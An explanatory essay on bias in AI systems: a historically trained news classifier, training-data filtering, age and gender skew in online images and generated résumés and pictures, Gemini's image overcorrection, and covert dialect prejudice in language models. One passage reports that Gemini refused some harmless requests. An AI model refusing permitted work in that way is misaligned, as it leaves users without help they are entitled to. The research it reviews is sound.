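Filters learn from texts that people considered good, and other classifiers learn from categories that people assigned, sometimes decades earlier. In *Impacts of Racial Bias in Historical Training Data for News AI*, Bhargava, Jespersen and colleagues (2025) examined a program that assigns topics to news stories. It had learned from New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007, which the newspaper's staff had labelled by subject. One of its 600 labels was "blacks", which appears on 22,332 articles in the archive.

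To find out what the program had learned, the researchers repeatedly changed the words of an article and recorded the effect on its score for the label. Words such as "racial", "racism", "Hispanic", "minorities" and "women" raised the score. The program seemed to treat the label partly as a sign that a story was about racism.

It did not reliably detect racism either. The researchers tested it on two articles about discrimination against Asian Americans during the Covid-19 pandemic. One from Fox News scored 0.35, above the label's threshold of 0.2, mainly because it contained the word "racism". One from CNN scored 0.04, and the program labelled it as health news. Three of four articles about Black Lives Matter scored between 0.65 and 0.77, but the fourth scored 0.02 because it mostly used the abbreviation "BLM", which is newer than the archive.

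Savage (2025) writes in *How dated social beliefs enter modern news analysis through AI tools* that the program missed stories that used only the abbreviation "BLM", but the researchers tested only one such story. They picked all the modern examples by hand, so the examples show possible errors but not how common those errors are. The program is also much simpler than a current language model, which would probably recognise the abbreviation.

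The analysis of the archive is better evidence of how old categories persist. In 1992, an editor might have labeled a story about a discrimination lawsuit "blacks" but filed a story about a Black astronomer only under "astronomy". Each choice seems reasonable, but a program trained on thousands of them would learn to associate Black people with lawsuits more than with science. A newsroom that now used the program to find stories about Black Americans would get the stories about lawsuits and miss the one about the astronomer.

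The results fit this pattern. The highest-scoring articles, both in the archive and in national news from 2023, were often about police, courts and violence. Bhargava and colleagues also tested 437 articles from news outlets that serve Black communities. Among articles above the threshold, those from these outlets tended to score lower than those from the other sources. Their highest-scoring articles also covered a wider range of subjects, and fewer were about policing.

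A category can also disappear because its labels are rare. The archive had labels for Asian Americans, but the program included only the 600 most common labels, and the ones for Asian Americans were not among them, so it had no suitable label for the pandemic stories. More articles from the same archive would not have fixed this, because the newspaper's staff would have labelled them in the same way.

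### The case for filtering

Developers have good reasons to filter. Spam and abuse waste computing power, and a model can learn to repeat them. In *TBDFiltering* (2026), models trained on filtered text did significantly better on eight common tests than models trained on a random sample of the same size. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that training several times on a small, strictly filtered set of German texts worked better than training once on a larger, less filtered one. A better model can benefit everyone who uses it, including people whose writing the filter removed.

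However, these gains depend on which tests are used to measure them. Deas and colleagues point out that common tests draw on sources such as academic exams and are unlikely to contain African American Language. A developer who chooses filters by scores on these tests would not notice that a model had become worse at understanding African American Language speakers. Removing a text does not always harm its writer, since some people do not want companies to train on their work.

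### What the alternatives cost

**Different reference texts.** Developers could add good examples from more kinds of writers, such as oral histories, poetry or local newspapers. *Gaperon* mixed FineWeb-Edu with text selected by a broader standard, including clarity and general usefulness. This can lower test scores. Nait Saada and colleagues compared several sets of good examples and got the best results on one science test by using the test's own material. New examples would also reflect the preferences of whoever chose them. Institutional archives are not neutral either. Gururangan and colleagues note that they have often favoured colonisers' accounts over those of the colonised. Adding more African American Language without its speakers' consent could expose private writing or spread more caricatures.

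**Published removal rates.** Stranisci and colleagues want developers to publish how often word lists flag text about different groups. This would let outsiders see a skew before anyone trains a model, and developers could keep their filters. But calculating these rates requires knowing who wrote a text or whom it describes. Collecting that information on a large scale could amount to surveillance, and guessing it from the wording produces errors like those of the dialect classifier. The rates also don't show which differences are acceptable, because a high rate may reflect a prejudiced filter or a group of pages with more spam.

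Mohri and colleagues trained models on a small sample of unfiltered web text and on five filtered versions of it. The smaller models did better with filtering, but models with at least 330 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) did best on the unfiltered text if they trained on it for long enough. Large models even benefited from extra pages with the words in random order, perhaps because they could still learn which words appear together.

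The main drawback is the computing power required. The researchers project that training on the full web collection would start to give better results than training on one standard filtered version at about 10<sup>30</sup> operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for today's largest training runs. They mainly measured how well models predicted text from collections that were themselves filtered or written by AI, though they also ran some common question-answering tests. They did not test whether the models became more abusive or understood more kinds of speakers.

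Unfiltered text would still reflect who publishes most. In the earlier example, removing the filter would return group B to 10 percent of the pages, even if B made up 30 percent of the population. It would also keep all the copied government scripts.

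## Women's ages in online pictures and AI-written résumés, and Gemini's image correction

Pictures from the web can be skewed as a group even when each one is a genuine photograph of a real person. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, Nature, 2025) examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. Women looked younger than men on average on all five platforms.

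The largest set came from Google Images searches for 3,495 social categories, including occupations such as "doctor" and roles such as "neighbour". Nine language models also associated women with youth.

### Why age is easier to check than most stereotypes

Most studies of stereotypes can't check them against facts. If pictures made nurses look kinder than lawyers, for example, no record could show whether nurses are kinder. Age is easier to check because US Census data include the ages of working women and men. These data have shown no clear age difference between them since 2009, so the workforce as a whole does not explain a consistent age gap in pictures.

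The researchers paid 6,392 people to judge faces from Google and Wikipedia. Three people placed each face in one of seven age bands, such as 25 to 34 or 35 to 54. In ordinary Google searches, women were on average 0.37 of a band younger than men. The gap was still 0.29 of a band when the researchers searched for "female doctor" and "male doctor" separately, so women appearing more often in pictures of jobs that young people do does not fully explain it.

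Make-up or lighting could make a woman look younger than she is, so the researchers also used dated photographs of celebrities whose birth dates are public. The women were 6.5 years younger than the men on IMDb, 5.35 years younger in Google Images and 3.27 years younger on Wikipedia. These are real ages, so the gap probably comes from which people the entertainment industry hires and promotes.

The comparison with the workforce is rough. There are no Census figures for age by both gender and occupation, so the researchers grouped 867 occupations into five broad industries. In sales, services and production, working women were older than working men in every year they examined, yet Google Images showed the men as older. In management and natural resources, the age gap in the pictures was larger than the gap in the workforce in any of those years.

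Comparing whole industries cannot show that pictures of a particular occupation are wrong. If women entered surgery in large numbers only recently, for example, female surgeons might really be younger than male surgeons. The same explanation might partly account for the paper's finding that the gap is widest in occupations with high status and pay, because some of these jobs were closed to women for a long time.

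The age gap is also only weakly linked to an occupation's status. It had a correlation of 0.08 with how highly 1,002 Americans rated an occupation and 0.11 with the occupation's median earnings. Earnings therefore account for only about 1 percent of the variation in the age gap.

### An experiment with image searches

Guilbeault and colleagues then tested whether looking at such pictures changes what people believe. They randomly divided 459 Americans into two groups. One group searched Google Images for occupations, uploaded a picture of each and estimated the average age of people in that job. The other group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars, before making the same estimates.

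People who uploaded a picture of a woman gave age estimates 5.46 years lower than people who uploaded a picture of a man. Most of this gap probably wasn't caused by the pictures, because participants chose which ones to upload and many already held the stereotype. In the group that saw no pictures of occupations, people who thought a job was mostly done by women guessed an average age 2.15 years lower than people who thought it was mostly done by men. Searching for pictures widened that gap by 0.84 years, which is a better estimate of the search's effect.

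The evidence on hiring is weaker. The group that saw no pictures of occupations also gave the ideal age for a new employee in each job. They preferred younger people for jobs they associated with women and older people for jobs they associated with men (a correlation of 0.58). This shows that people's hiring preferences follow the stereotype, but it cannot support the claim in the paper's abstract that image searches strengthened those preferences.

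### ChatGPT's résumés

In June 2024, the researchers had ChatGPT, running the small model GPT-4o mini, write résumés for 54 occupations and then score them from 1 to 100. The paper reports that ChatGPT scored 39,560 résumés, which Nature Asia's press release rounds to 40,000. The researchers supplied names for 34,560 of them, half women's and half men's, and the main age result comes from this group.

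The researchers matched the women's and men's names for popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest. ChatGPT made applicants with women's names 1.6 years younger on average than those with men's names, with graduation dates 1.3 years more recent and 0.9 years less experience. Résumés written without a name fell in between, so ChatGPT made women younger and men older than its default.

ChatGPT gave older applicants higher scores, and age helped men slightly more than women. Ten extra years raised a man's score by about 0.4 points more than a woman's on a 100-point scale. Older men got the highest scores, but young women scored higher than young men.

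The scores do not show how ChatGPT would rate a woman and a man with the same career, because the résumés differed in more than the name. Older applicants had usually worked longer, and an employer might reasonably prefer more experience. A counterfactual test would give ChatGPT the same résumé under a woman's name and a man's name.

Real applicants would also normally supply their own dates, so the age skew is more likely to matter when a model invents people, for example for a training course or an advertisement. As with the care summaries, the pattern appears only across many outputs.

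### How a generator can exaggerate a majority

An image generator can produce a more lopsided set of people than its training data contained. Suppose 70% of the photographs of engineers in a training collection show men. A generator that followed this proportion would draw a man 70% of the time, but one that always chose the most likely kind of engineer would draw a man every time.

Many systems fall somewhere in between. If *p* is the share of men in the data and *k* measures how strongly the generator favours likely outputs, a simple model is:

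$$\text{share of men in the output} = \frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

With *k* = 1, the output is 70 percent men, the same as the data. The share rises to 84 percent with *k* = 2 and 93 percent with *k* = 3. Small groups lose the most. A group in 10 percent of the photographs would appear in only about 0.1 percent of the pictures with *k* = 3.

Unlikely outputs are more often garbled or irrelevant, so developers have a reason to favour likely ones. In language models, a setting called temperature controls how varied the word choice is, and lowering it has roughly the same effect as raising *k*. Many image generators use guidance, which strengthens the features the model associates with the prompt and can have a similar effect.

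The clearest evidence of this pattern comes from *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), in which four language models wrote over 1.5 million profiles of invented American workers in 41 occupations. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium each gave every worker the same gender, and GPT-4 did so for 99 percent of workers.

But in 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the models wrote mostly about the gender that is in the minority in that occupation, and in 20 of these they favoured women. All four models made most chefs women, although women are 23 percent of American chefs. Gemini 2.5 made 85 percent of software developers women, compared with 20 percent in the workforce. Van der Linden and colleagues think that developers' attempts to increase diversity have overcorrected in some models.

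Pictures do not simply exaggerate stereotypes either. However, in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, Contreras (2025) tested 13 commercial image generators and concluded that they amplify gender stereotypes.

| Type of job | Men in US labour data | Men in generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 81.1% | 93.0% |
| Not stereotyped | 49.8% | 68.3% |
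| Stereotypically female | 17.0% | 22.5% |

The first row does show an exaggerated majority. In the last row, however, the generators slightly understated the majority of women. A general tendency to draw men explains all three rows better. (Contreras works for a company that sells such tests.)

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, found the same tendency in four versions of the open model Stable Diffusion. For ten occupations that women have historically dominated, including nursing and social work, 57.6 percent of the pictures showed men.

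### Gemini's Vikings and Nazi soldiers

Google tried to correct such patterns in its chatbot Gemini, which began generating images of people in early February 2024. Users soon found that it also diversified people from history. Gizmodo (2024) mentions Black Vikings and Black Nazi soldiers, as well as apparent refusals to draw white people. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reports that critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke". Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people about three weeks after the launch.

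Raghavan (2024), the executive responsible for Google Search, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because it has users all over the world. Someone who asks for football players, or for a person walking a dog, probably does not want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Gemini had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan wrote that a user who asks for a white veterinarian or a Black teacher should get exactly that.

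He wrote that Google had built the feature on an image model called Imagen 2. He blamed the way Google tuned the feature, but did not explain how the tuning worked or mention the model's training data. One way to tune such a feature is to add words to the user's prompt before the image model receives it. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, noticed that OpenAI was changing their DALL·E prompts in the background, and suggested this may be why DALL·E drew more women than men.

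Instructions to make generated images more diverse are hard to calibrate. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) tested image prompts with added requests for more diversity. With these prompts, DALL·E 3 showed only women as chief executives and software engineers, and xAI's Grok-2 showed few or no white people in several occupations.

Gemini's images of Nazi soldiers were obviously wrong because users knew what the real ones looked like. The same rule could produce a mixed group of football players without anyone noticing, and many people would not consider that a mistake. Whether it is a mistake depends on what mix of people the generator should aim for.

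### Three targets for a picture

A developer could try to match **the actual population**, using official statistics. This is the only one of the three targets that ties a picture to the facts, and it would have prevented the Black Vikings. But the developer has to choose a population, and American figures would make little sense for a user in Nigeria. Official categories can also be too broad. Gupta and Brown point out that women make up 48 percent of American scientists, but about 20 percent of physicists and 75 percent of psychologists.

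Categories can also distort the comparison. In the profiles van der Linden and colleagues collected, the share of white workers averaged 31 percentage points below the official figure. Part of this gap arises because official statistics count many Hispanic workers as white too, whereas the models nearly always gave each person a single label.

Accurate proportions would also repeat existing inequalities. Women are 8 percent of American firefighters, so a textbook with ten pictures of firefighters would probably include one woman or none. A publisher who wants girls to consider the job could reasonably include more women.

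A generator could instead reproduce the proportions in its training pictures. Nobody would have to decide what a fair mix is, but the result would depend on who publishes photographs and of whom. In one collection of faces that researchers use to train recognition programs, Guilbeault and colleagues found that the women were 5.1 years younger than the men. A generator that copied this collection perfectly would show an age gap that the workforce does not have. If the training data were secret, outsiders could not check the result against it.

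**Equal shares.** Showing every group equally often would make women and minorities more visible and requires no statistics. But it gives absurd results for pictures of Vikings. Someone also still has to decide which groups to count, since equal numbers of women and men don't determine how many people should be Asian, old or disabled. A set of pictures could also be half women and still show every woman as 28 and every man as 45.

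These targets apply to proportions across many pictures, so they don't determine who should appear in a single one. A developer might want 8 percent of pictured firefighters to be women, but a user who asks for one firefighter gets either a man or a woman. If the generator chooses the most likely person each time, every user gets a man, whatever overall proportions the developer intended. Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026), in *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, found a related pattern in GPT Image 2 and Google's Imagen 4. Their pictures for software engineering lectures usually showed diverse groups, but those with only one person mostly showed a light-skinned man. About 74 percent of American computer science students are men, so even a generator that matched the student population would mostly draw men.

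Google's explanation implies that general requests should produce a range of people, historical requests should produce historically accurate pictures, and users who specify what they want should get it. This seems more sensible than applying one rule to everything, but it is difficult to decide which rule a request falls under. A picture of "a medieval king" might be for a history lesson or a fantasy novel, and the generator receives only the prompt.

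### Have the pictures changed?

The share of women in generated pictures has fallen in some newer models and risen in others. In Gupta and Brown's tests, the share of men rose from 77 percent in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 81 percent in SDXL, then fell to 70 percent in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Among pictures of pilots, however, the share of men rose from 80–88 percent in the earlier versions to 98 percent in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Among the commercial generators that Contreras tested in 2025, the share of men ranged from 47 percent for Runway's Gen-4 to 73 percent for Recraft V3.

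Companies' defaults can differ even more when the prompt names no occupation. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) generated 3,200 pictures in January 2026 with four prompts that specified only a photorealistic human.

| Prompt | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
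| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

Two companies' models produced nearly opposite results for the same request, and the results from OpenAI's model reversed when one word changed. A program that guessed people's race labelled about 96 percent of the people in each model's output as white. That figure may be too high for Gemini, because many of the people it generated had medium skin tones.

The estimated ages also fit the pattern in the Nature paper. The people GPT Image 1.5 generated for "a human being" were almost all men, with an average estimated age of 33.7, while those for "someone" were mostly women, with an average of 29.0. This is only weak evidence, because the prompts differed in wording as well as in the gender mix they produced.

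*Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. It compared pictures of a man and a woman in each of 20 occupations, made by four open image generators. Each pair started from the same random noise, so only the word for the person's gender differed. The women looked younger than the men in 79 of the 80 combinations of generator and occupation, by 1.8 to 9.1 years on average. In three of the four generators, the gap was wider in better-paid occupations.

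The generators also more often showed men working at the task and holding the tools, and women posing or smiling at the camera. This difference appeared only when the prompt named an occupation, whereas the age gap also appeared in plain portraits. Counting women and men would miss both differences, since every generator nearly always drew the gender specified in the prompt. All four generators date from 2024 or earlier, so newer commercial ones might do better.

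Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) did include newer generators in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, and found another persistent skew, towards attractive faces. They tested 27 generators released between 2022 and 2026, with prompts that never mentioned looks. American adults rated the attractiveness of a sample of the faces from 1 to 7. For all 23 generators with enough rated pictures, the faces scored higher than those in photographs of real people, by 0.34 to 2.06 points.

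Automated scores suggested that this gap was shrinking in newer versions, but in human ratings it grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points between Midjourney's version 6 and version 8. The gap in human ratings fell only slightly between OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and GPT Image 2, from 2.06 to 1.81.

Faces generated from prompts for Nigerian, Black and Ethiopian people also got the lowest automated scores. The scoring programs may be biased, so Alvero and colleagues ran them on real photographs. On the main measure, the gap between white and Black faces was 0.23 standard deviations in photographs and 0.61 in generated pictures. The generators therefore seem to have widened the gap, even if the scoring programs are biased.

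These pictures may affect how people judge real applicants. In an experiment with 570 Americans, participants who had seen job applications with very attractive AI-generated faces put 72.5 percent of a later set of real faces through to an interview, compared with 77.4 percent of the same set for participants who had seen ordinary photographs. The researchers picked AI faces that people had rated highly, so typical generated pictures may have a weaker effect.

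Chakraborty and colleagues also tried to correct the depictions without changing who appears. An image generator starts from random noise and refines it in steps, settling the layout in roughly the first 10 to 20 percent. For the early steps, the researchers had the generator follow the average of its predictions for a man and for a woman. After that, it followed only the user's prompt. The pictures now showed both men and women doing the job, and at least 95 percent still showed the requested gender. The correction removed 58 to 72 percent of the differences in posture, activity and objects that appeared when the prompt named an occupation, but only 29 to 40 percent of the age gap. The researchers think closing the rest of that gap would require changing the later steps, when the generator fills in details such as the face.

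## Dialect prejudice that remains after safety training

Companies can adjust how an image generator responds to words such as "woman" or "Black" because users type those words. But even when nobody states a person's race, a language model can pick up signs of it, such as grammar. Bias is overt when a model expresses it about a group named in the prompt, and covert when it shows in the model's associations or decisions even though the model rejects it when asked directly.

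Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, found a large gap between the two. When a prompt named African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated them only with positive words, such as "brilliant". When the prompt instead quoted someone writing in African American English, the same models favoured negative words, such as "lazy". (African American English is another name for African American Language, the variety that many quality filters score lower than mainstream English.)

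### Matched guise probing

In a matched guise experiment, sociolinguists play recordings in two languages or dialects and ask listeners what the speakers are like. Hofmann and colleagues adapted this for language models, using tweets instead of recordings. One tweet begins, "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", which becomes "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" in the Standardized American English version.

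The researchers placed each tweet in a prompt such as "a person who says [tweet] tends to be". They then recorded the probability that the model gave to various adjectives as the next word. They scored each adjective *x* as follows:

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{P(x \mid \text{African American English text } i)}{P(x \mid \text{Standardized American English text } i)}$$

Suppose "lazy" has a probability of 0.002 after the first tweet and 0.001 after the second. The ratio is 2, and its natural logarithm is 0.69. The score is the average of this logarithm over 2,019 such pairs. A positive score means the model associates the word more with African American English, and a negative score means the opposite.

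This counterfactual test changes only the dialect. It can detect preferences too weak to affect what the model writes, so a user may not notice anything even when the score is clear.

The researchers also ran a version with unpaired tweets, because people who write in different dialects often write about different subjects. This version is more realistic, but it cannot separate the effect of dialect from that of subject. The two versions gave similar results overall, and the published figures combine them. The study covered 12 models from five families: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

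### Traits, jobs and court decisions

The adjectives came from studies, starting in 1933, in which Americans picked the five words from a list that best described an ethnic group. The words that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most with African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the top five for African Americans in 1933 and 1951. Hofmann and colleagues used people's ratings of how favourable each word is to compare the results, and concluded that the models' covert stereotypes were more negative than any recorded in these studies.

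That comparison is not quite fair, because the people in those studies were asked about a race and the models were responding to a dialect. People might also judge the dialect more harshly than the race. Hofmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which listeners rated a Black speaker as more criminal and his or her alibi as less trustworthy when the speaker used African American English. A better baseline would be people's opinions of whoever wrote the same tweets.

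The researchers tested Appalachian English and texts containing errors, and found that a general bias against text that departs from standard English could not adequately explain the results. All eight features of African American English that they tested separately, including "ain't" and "finna" (about to), evoked the stereotypes, and texts with more of these features evoked them more strongly.

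The researchers then replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. The average score was −0.046, meaning job titles were roughly 4.5 percent less likely after a text in African American English. The jobs least associated with the dialect included psychologist, professor and economist, while cook, soldier and guard were among the most associated. Association with the dialect accounted for about 19 percent of the variation in the jobs' prestige.

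In the court experiments, the only evidence was a statement by the defendant. This statement was one of the same tweets and had nothing to do with a crime. The models convicted the defendant in 68.7 percent of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1 percent when it was in Standardized American English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose a death sentence over a life sentence in 27.7 percent of cases with African American English and 22.8 percent with Standardized American English.

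The differences matter more than the percentages. Before counting a decision, the researchers adjusted for how likely each outcome was without any tweet. A "death sentence" therefore means that the tweet shifted the model towards "death", even if "life" remained more likely. Real trials also involve other evidence, which the researchers left out to isolate the effect of dialect.

### Larger models and human feedback

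Larger models were better at predicting text in African American English and showed less overt prejudice against its speakers, but their covert prejudice was stronger. The group of largest models contained only GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained with human feedback, so its result does not isolate the effect of size.

The researchers examined the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3.5 with its predecessor GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained without it. The table shows how favourable each model's five strongest associations were, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

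| Prompt | GPT-3, no human feedback | GPT-3.5, human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Names the race (overt) | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Quotes the dialect (covert) | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The overt associations became much more positive, while the strength of the covert stereotypes rose slightly, from 0.153 to 0.187, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.3). Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback hides the prejudice without removing it. They also write that models trained with human feedback have stronger covert prejudice, but their test does not support this. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and OpenAI may have made other changes between them besides the human feedback.

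### Word associations and paired decisions

*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap for other groups. GPT-4 did well on standard bias tests. For example, when a question did not give enough information to tell which of two people had done something, 98 percent of GPT-4's answers correctly said so.

The researchers then gave it a task based on the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair groups with words such as "pleasant". Reaction time isn't a useful measure for a model, so they asked it to write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, next to each word in a shuffled list. Half the words were about weddings and home, and the other half were about the office.

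The score is the share of Julia's words that are about home plus the share of Ben's words that are about the office, minus 1. It is 1 if the model always follows the stereotype (1 + 1 − 1) and 0 if half of each person's words fit the stereotype (0.5 + 0.5 − 1). A score below 0 means that the model tends to reverse the stereotype.

In a second test, the model wrote short profiles of two people and then divided two roles between them. For example, it had to decide which of Julia and Ben should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. The score is the share of decisions that follow the stereotype, so 0.5 is unbiased.

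The study tested eight models, including GPT-4, two versions of Claude 3 and three of Llama 2, for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The table gives some of the averages from the supplement to Bai and colleagues' article.

| Stereotype | Word association (0 is unbiased) | Paired decision (0.5 is unbiased) |
|---|---|---|
| Dark and light skin | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| The words "black" and "white" | 0.71 | 0.64 |
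| Disability | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Gender and career | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Gender and science | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Names associated with Black people | −0.03 | 0.72 |
| Names associated with Asian people | −0.03 | 0.78 |
| All 21 stereotypes | 0.24 | 0.65 |

GPT-4 averaged 0.39 on word associations and Claude 3 Opus 0.41, while the smallest Llama 2 model averaged 0.03. As in the dialect study, larger models tended to show stronger associations, but their decisions were not consistently more biased.

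The highest scores for race come from tests that use colour words such as "dark" and "black", which also appear in many negative phrases that have nothing to do with people. When the researchers used names instead, the association with unpleasant words disappeared on average. This may be because some of the names were weak clues to race. The surnames used for Black people included Johnson, for example, which is also common among white Americans.

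The name results were also unstable. GPT-4 scored 0.89 for Hispanic names in a pilot and about zero in the larger study. So the word test provides good evidence of some associations, such as between gender and career, but its highest scores may overstate prejudice against Black people.

### Why training can leave an association in place

In training from human feedback, raters can only reward or discourage what they notice in an answer. If an answer insults Black people, raters reject it, and the model becomes less likely to write similar statements.

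Suppose the model suggests that Ben lead the management workshop and Julia the wedding workshop. The answer is polite and plausible, so a rater has no reason to reject it. As with the care summaries, the skew appears only across many answers, but raters usually judge one answer or one pair at a time. The same is true when a model recommends a job to someone who writes in African American English.

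Training could still weaken an association that no rater saw, because models often apply what they learn in one situation to others. But training doesn't directly reward the model for weakening that association. According to Hofmann and colleagues, common human feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally.

Automatic moderation can also miss the problem. When Bai and colleagues ran GPT-4's answers through a moderation tool, it flagged 3 percent of the word lists from the test with "black" and "white" and none from the test on gender and career. The tool checked for categories such as hate, harassment and violence, and a list that pairs "Julia" with "wedding" fits none of them.

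Some parts of post-training may even add to the prejudice. Developers often use a reward model, a program that learns from human ratings to score a model's answers during training. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites earlier research in which reward models were about 4 percent less accurate on texts in African American Language and often gave mainstream English higher scores. A model trained to get high scores from such a program could learn to avoid the dialect.

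Removing every stereotyped association from a model may not be desirable either. Bai and colleagues point out that a model without them might be unable to recognise a stereotype in someone else's writing.

### Do the tests predict real decisions?

Bai and colleagues report that GPT-4's word associations predict its decisions. For each one-point increase in the association score, the odds of a decision against the disadvantaged group were 2.68 times as high. But GPT-4 wrote the associations and made the decision in the same prompt, so its decision may have just followed from the word list already in its context.

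The supplement's averages, which come from separate runs of the two tests, suggest a much weaker link. Across the 21 stereotypes, the association and decision scores are essentially uncorrelated (about −0.1). The mismatch is clearest for names, which had no average association but some of the most biased decisions. However, the two tests often measured different things. For names, the association test used pleasant and unpleasant words, while the decision was about who should apply for a high-status job.

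The decision test also forces the model to choose who leads the wedding workshop, so a model with only a slight preference for Julia may pick her nearly every time. GPT-4 was less biased when Bai and colleagues asked it to judge one person at a time. It recommended science for a female student 91 percent of the time and humanities 100 percent of the time. Ranking job applicants is closer to the forced choice, while advising a student is closer to judging one person at a time.

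A more realistic experiment would give a model complete job applications that differed only in dialect. In the résumé test with ChatGPT, the applicants' careers also differed. Qualifications might outweigh the effect of dialect, or the model might interpret the same qualifications less favourably because of the dialect. Many people switch to standard English in a formal application, so dialect is more likely to matter when a program screens social media posts or interview transcripts.

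The closest evidence from practical use comes from annotation, in which researchers and companies use models to label large numbers of texts. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) found that all 19 models it tested, from nine organisations, rated texts in African American English less favourably. It also warns that models may overcorrect when rating the employability of people with names associated with minorities. An auditor who tested only names could conclude that a model was unbiased or even favoured minorities, and miss the penalty for dialect.

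The same caution applies to Young and Matthews's study of pain treatment, which found no racial difference. The researchers stated each patient's race, so we can infer little from their result about how the models would treat a patient who described the pain in African American English.

### Newer models

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) repeats the dialect test on DeepSeek-V3, a small version of Llama 3.1 and a small GPT-4 model. It uses the same 2,019 pairs of tweets, but the models rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. This tests the models' actual answers, not only their probabilities.

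When the models rated each tweet separately, they gave the standard versions better scores on nearly every trait, mostly by small to moderate margins. The gap for articulateness was among the largest, at 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations, while the gap for determination was close to zero. When the models rated both versions together, the gaps usually grew, by an average of 52 percent for DeepSeek-V3. Other versions of Llama did not consistently show this increase.

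Some of these ratings may reflect formality. Paid workers wrote the standard versions and may also have tidied up the tweets, so a model could reasonably rate these versions as more sophisticated. Formality is a less convincing explanation for the lower intelligence ratings.

Kondapally and colleagues also found that telling a model which dialect each tweet was in often increased its bias when it compared the two versions. They present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues, but the two studies tested different labels. Hofmann and colleagues named a race, which human feedback teaches a model to treat carefully, while Kondapally and colleagues named a dialect. Calling one tweet "standard" may encourage the model to treat the other as incorrect. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found the same pattern for German. In 70 percent of the cases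 where its word association task showed a significant difference, naming the dialect produced more bias than using it. This suggests that training against racism does not automatically protect speakers of a dialect, even when the prompt names the dialect.

Results for the word association test are more mixed. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) tested newer models on 15 of the test's stereotypes, with and without reasoning (working through a problem in writing before answering).

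| Model | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, compared with o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning greatly reduced the scores for the OpenAI and Anthropic models but made no significant difference for the other two. The OpenAI result is less certain because it comes from comparing two different models. The scores aren't comparable with the earlier average of 0.24, because Apsel and Jones used only stereotypes that had already shown a consistent bias.

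The researchers then tried neutral words that usually appear in good or bad contexts, such as "restore" and "cause". Reasoning did not weaken those associations, so it does not seem to make models ignore word associations in general. One explanation is that reasoning gives a model the chance to apply values it learned in post-training. Reasoning weakened stereotypes about race and guilt the most, which are easy to recognise as offensive, and had almost no effect on those about skin tone.

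Apsel and Jones caution that the models may have become less biased or only better at this test. A list that pairs "Ben" and "Julia" with office and wedding words looks like a test of stereotypes, and a model's reasoning may identify it as one. A tweet in dialect is less likely to prompt reasoning about race. Repeating the dialect tests with reasoning switched on would help distinguish these explanations.

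The evidence for dialect prejudice is stronger than it was in 2024 because it now covers many newer models and a second language. But all these studies predate the leading models of late 2026, and none followed real applicants or defendants.

### Attempts at repair

Kondapally and colleagues tried to remove the prejudice from Llama 3.1 with further training. They trained the model to give the African American English version of each tweet the same score it had given the standard version. When the model rated tweets separately, the gap between the dialects shrank for about half the traits but grew for others. When it compared the two versions directly, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight. Instructing the model to be fair sometimes worked better, but the results varied with the wording and between runs.

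Asking a model to check its own answer may also help. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT completed the word association test and, when asked whether it could be wrong, immediately pointed out the bias in its answer. A model can therefore sometimes recognise a stereotype it has just reproduced, but the user has to suspect a problem and ask.

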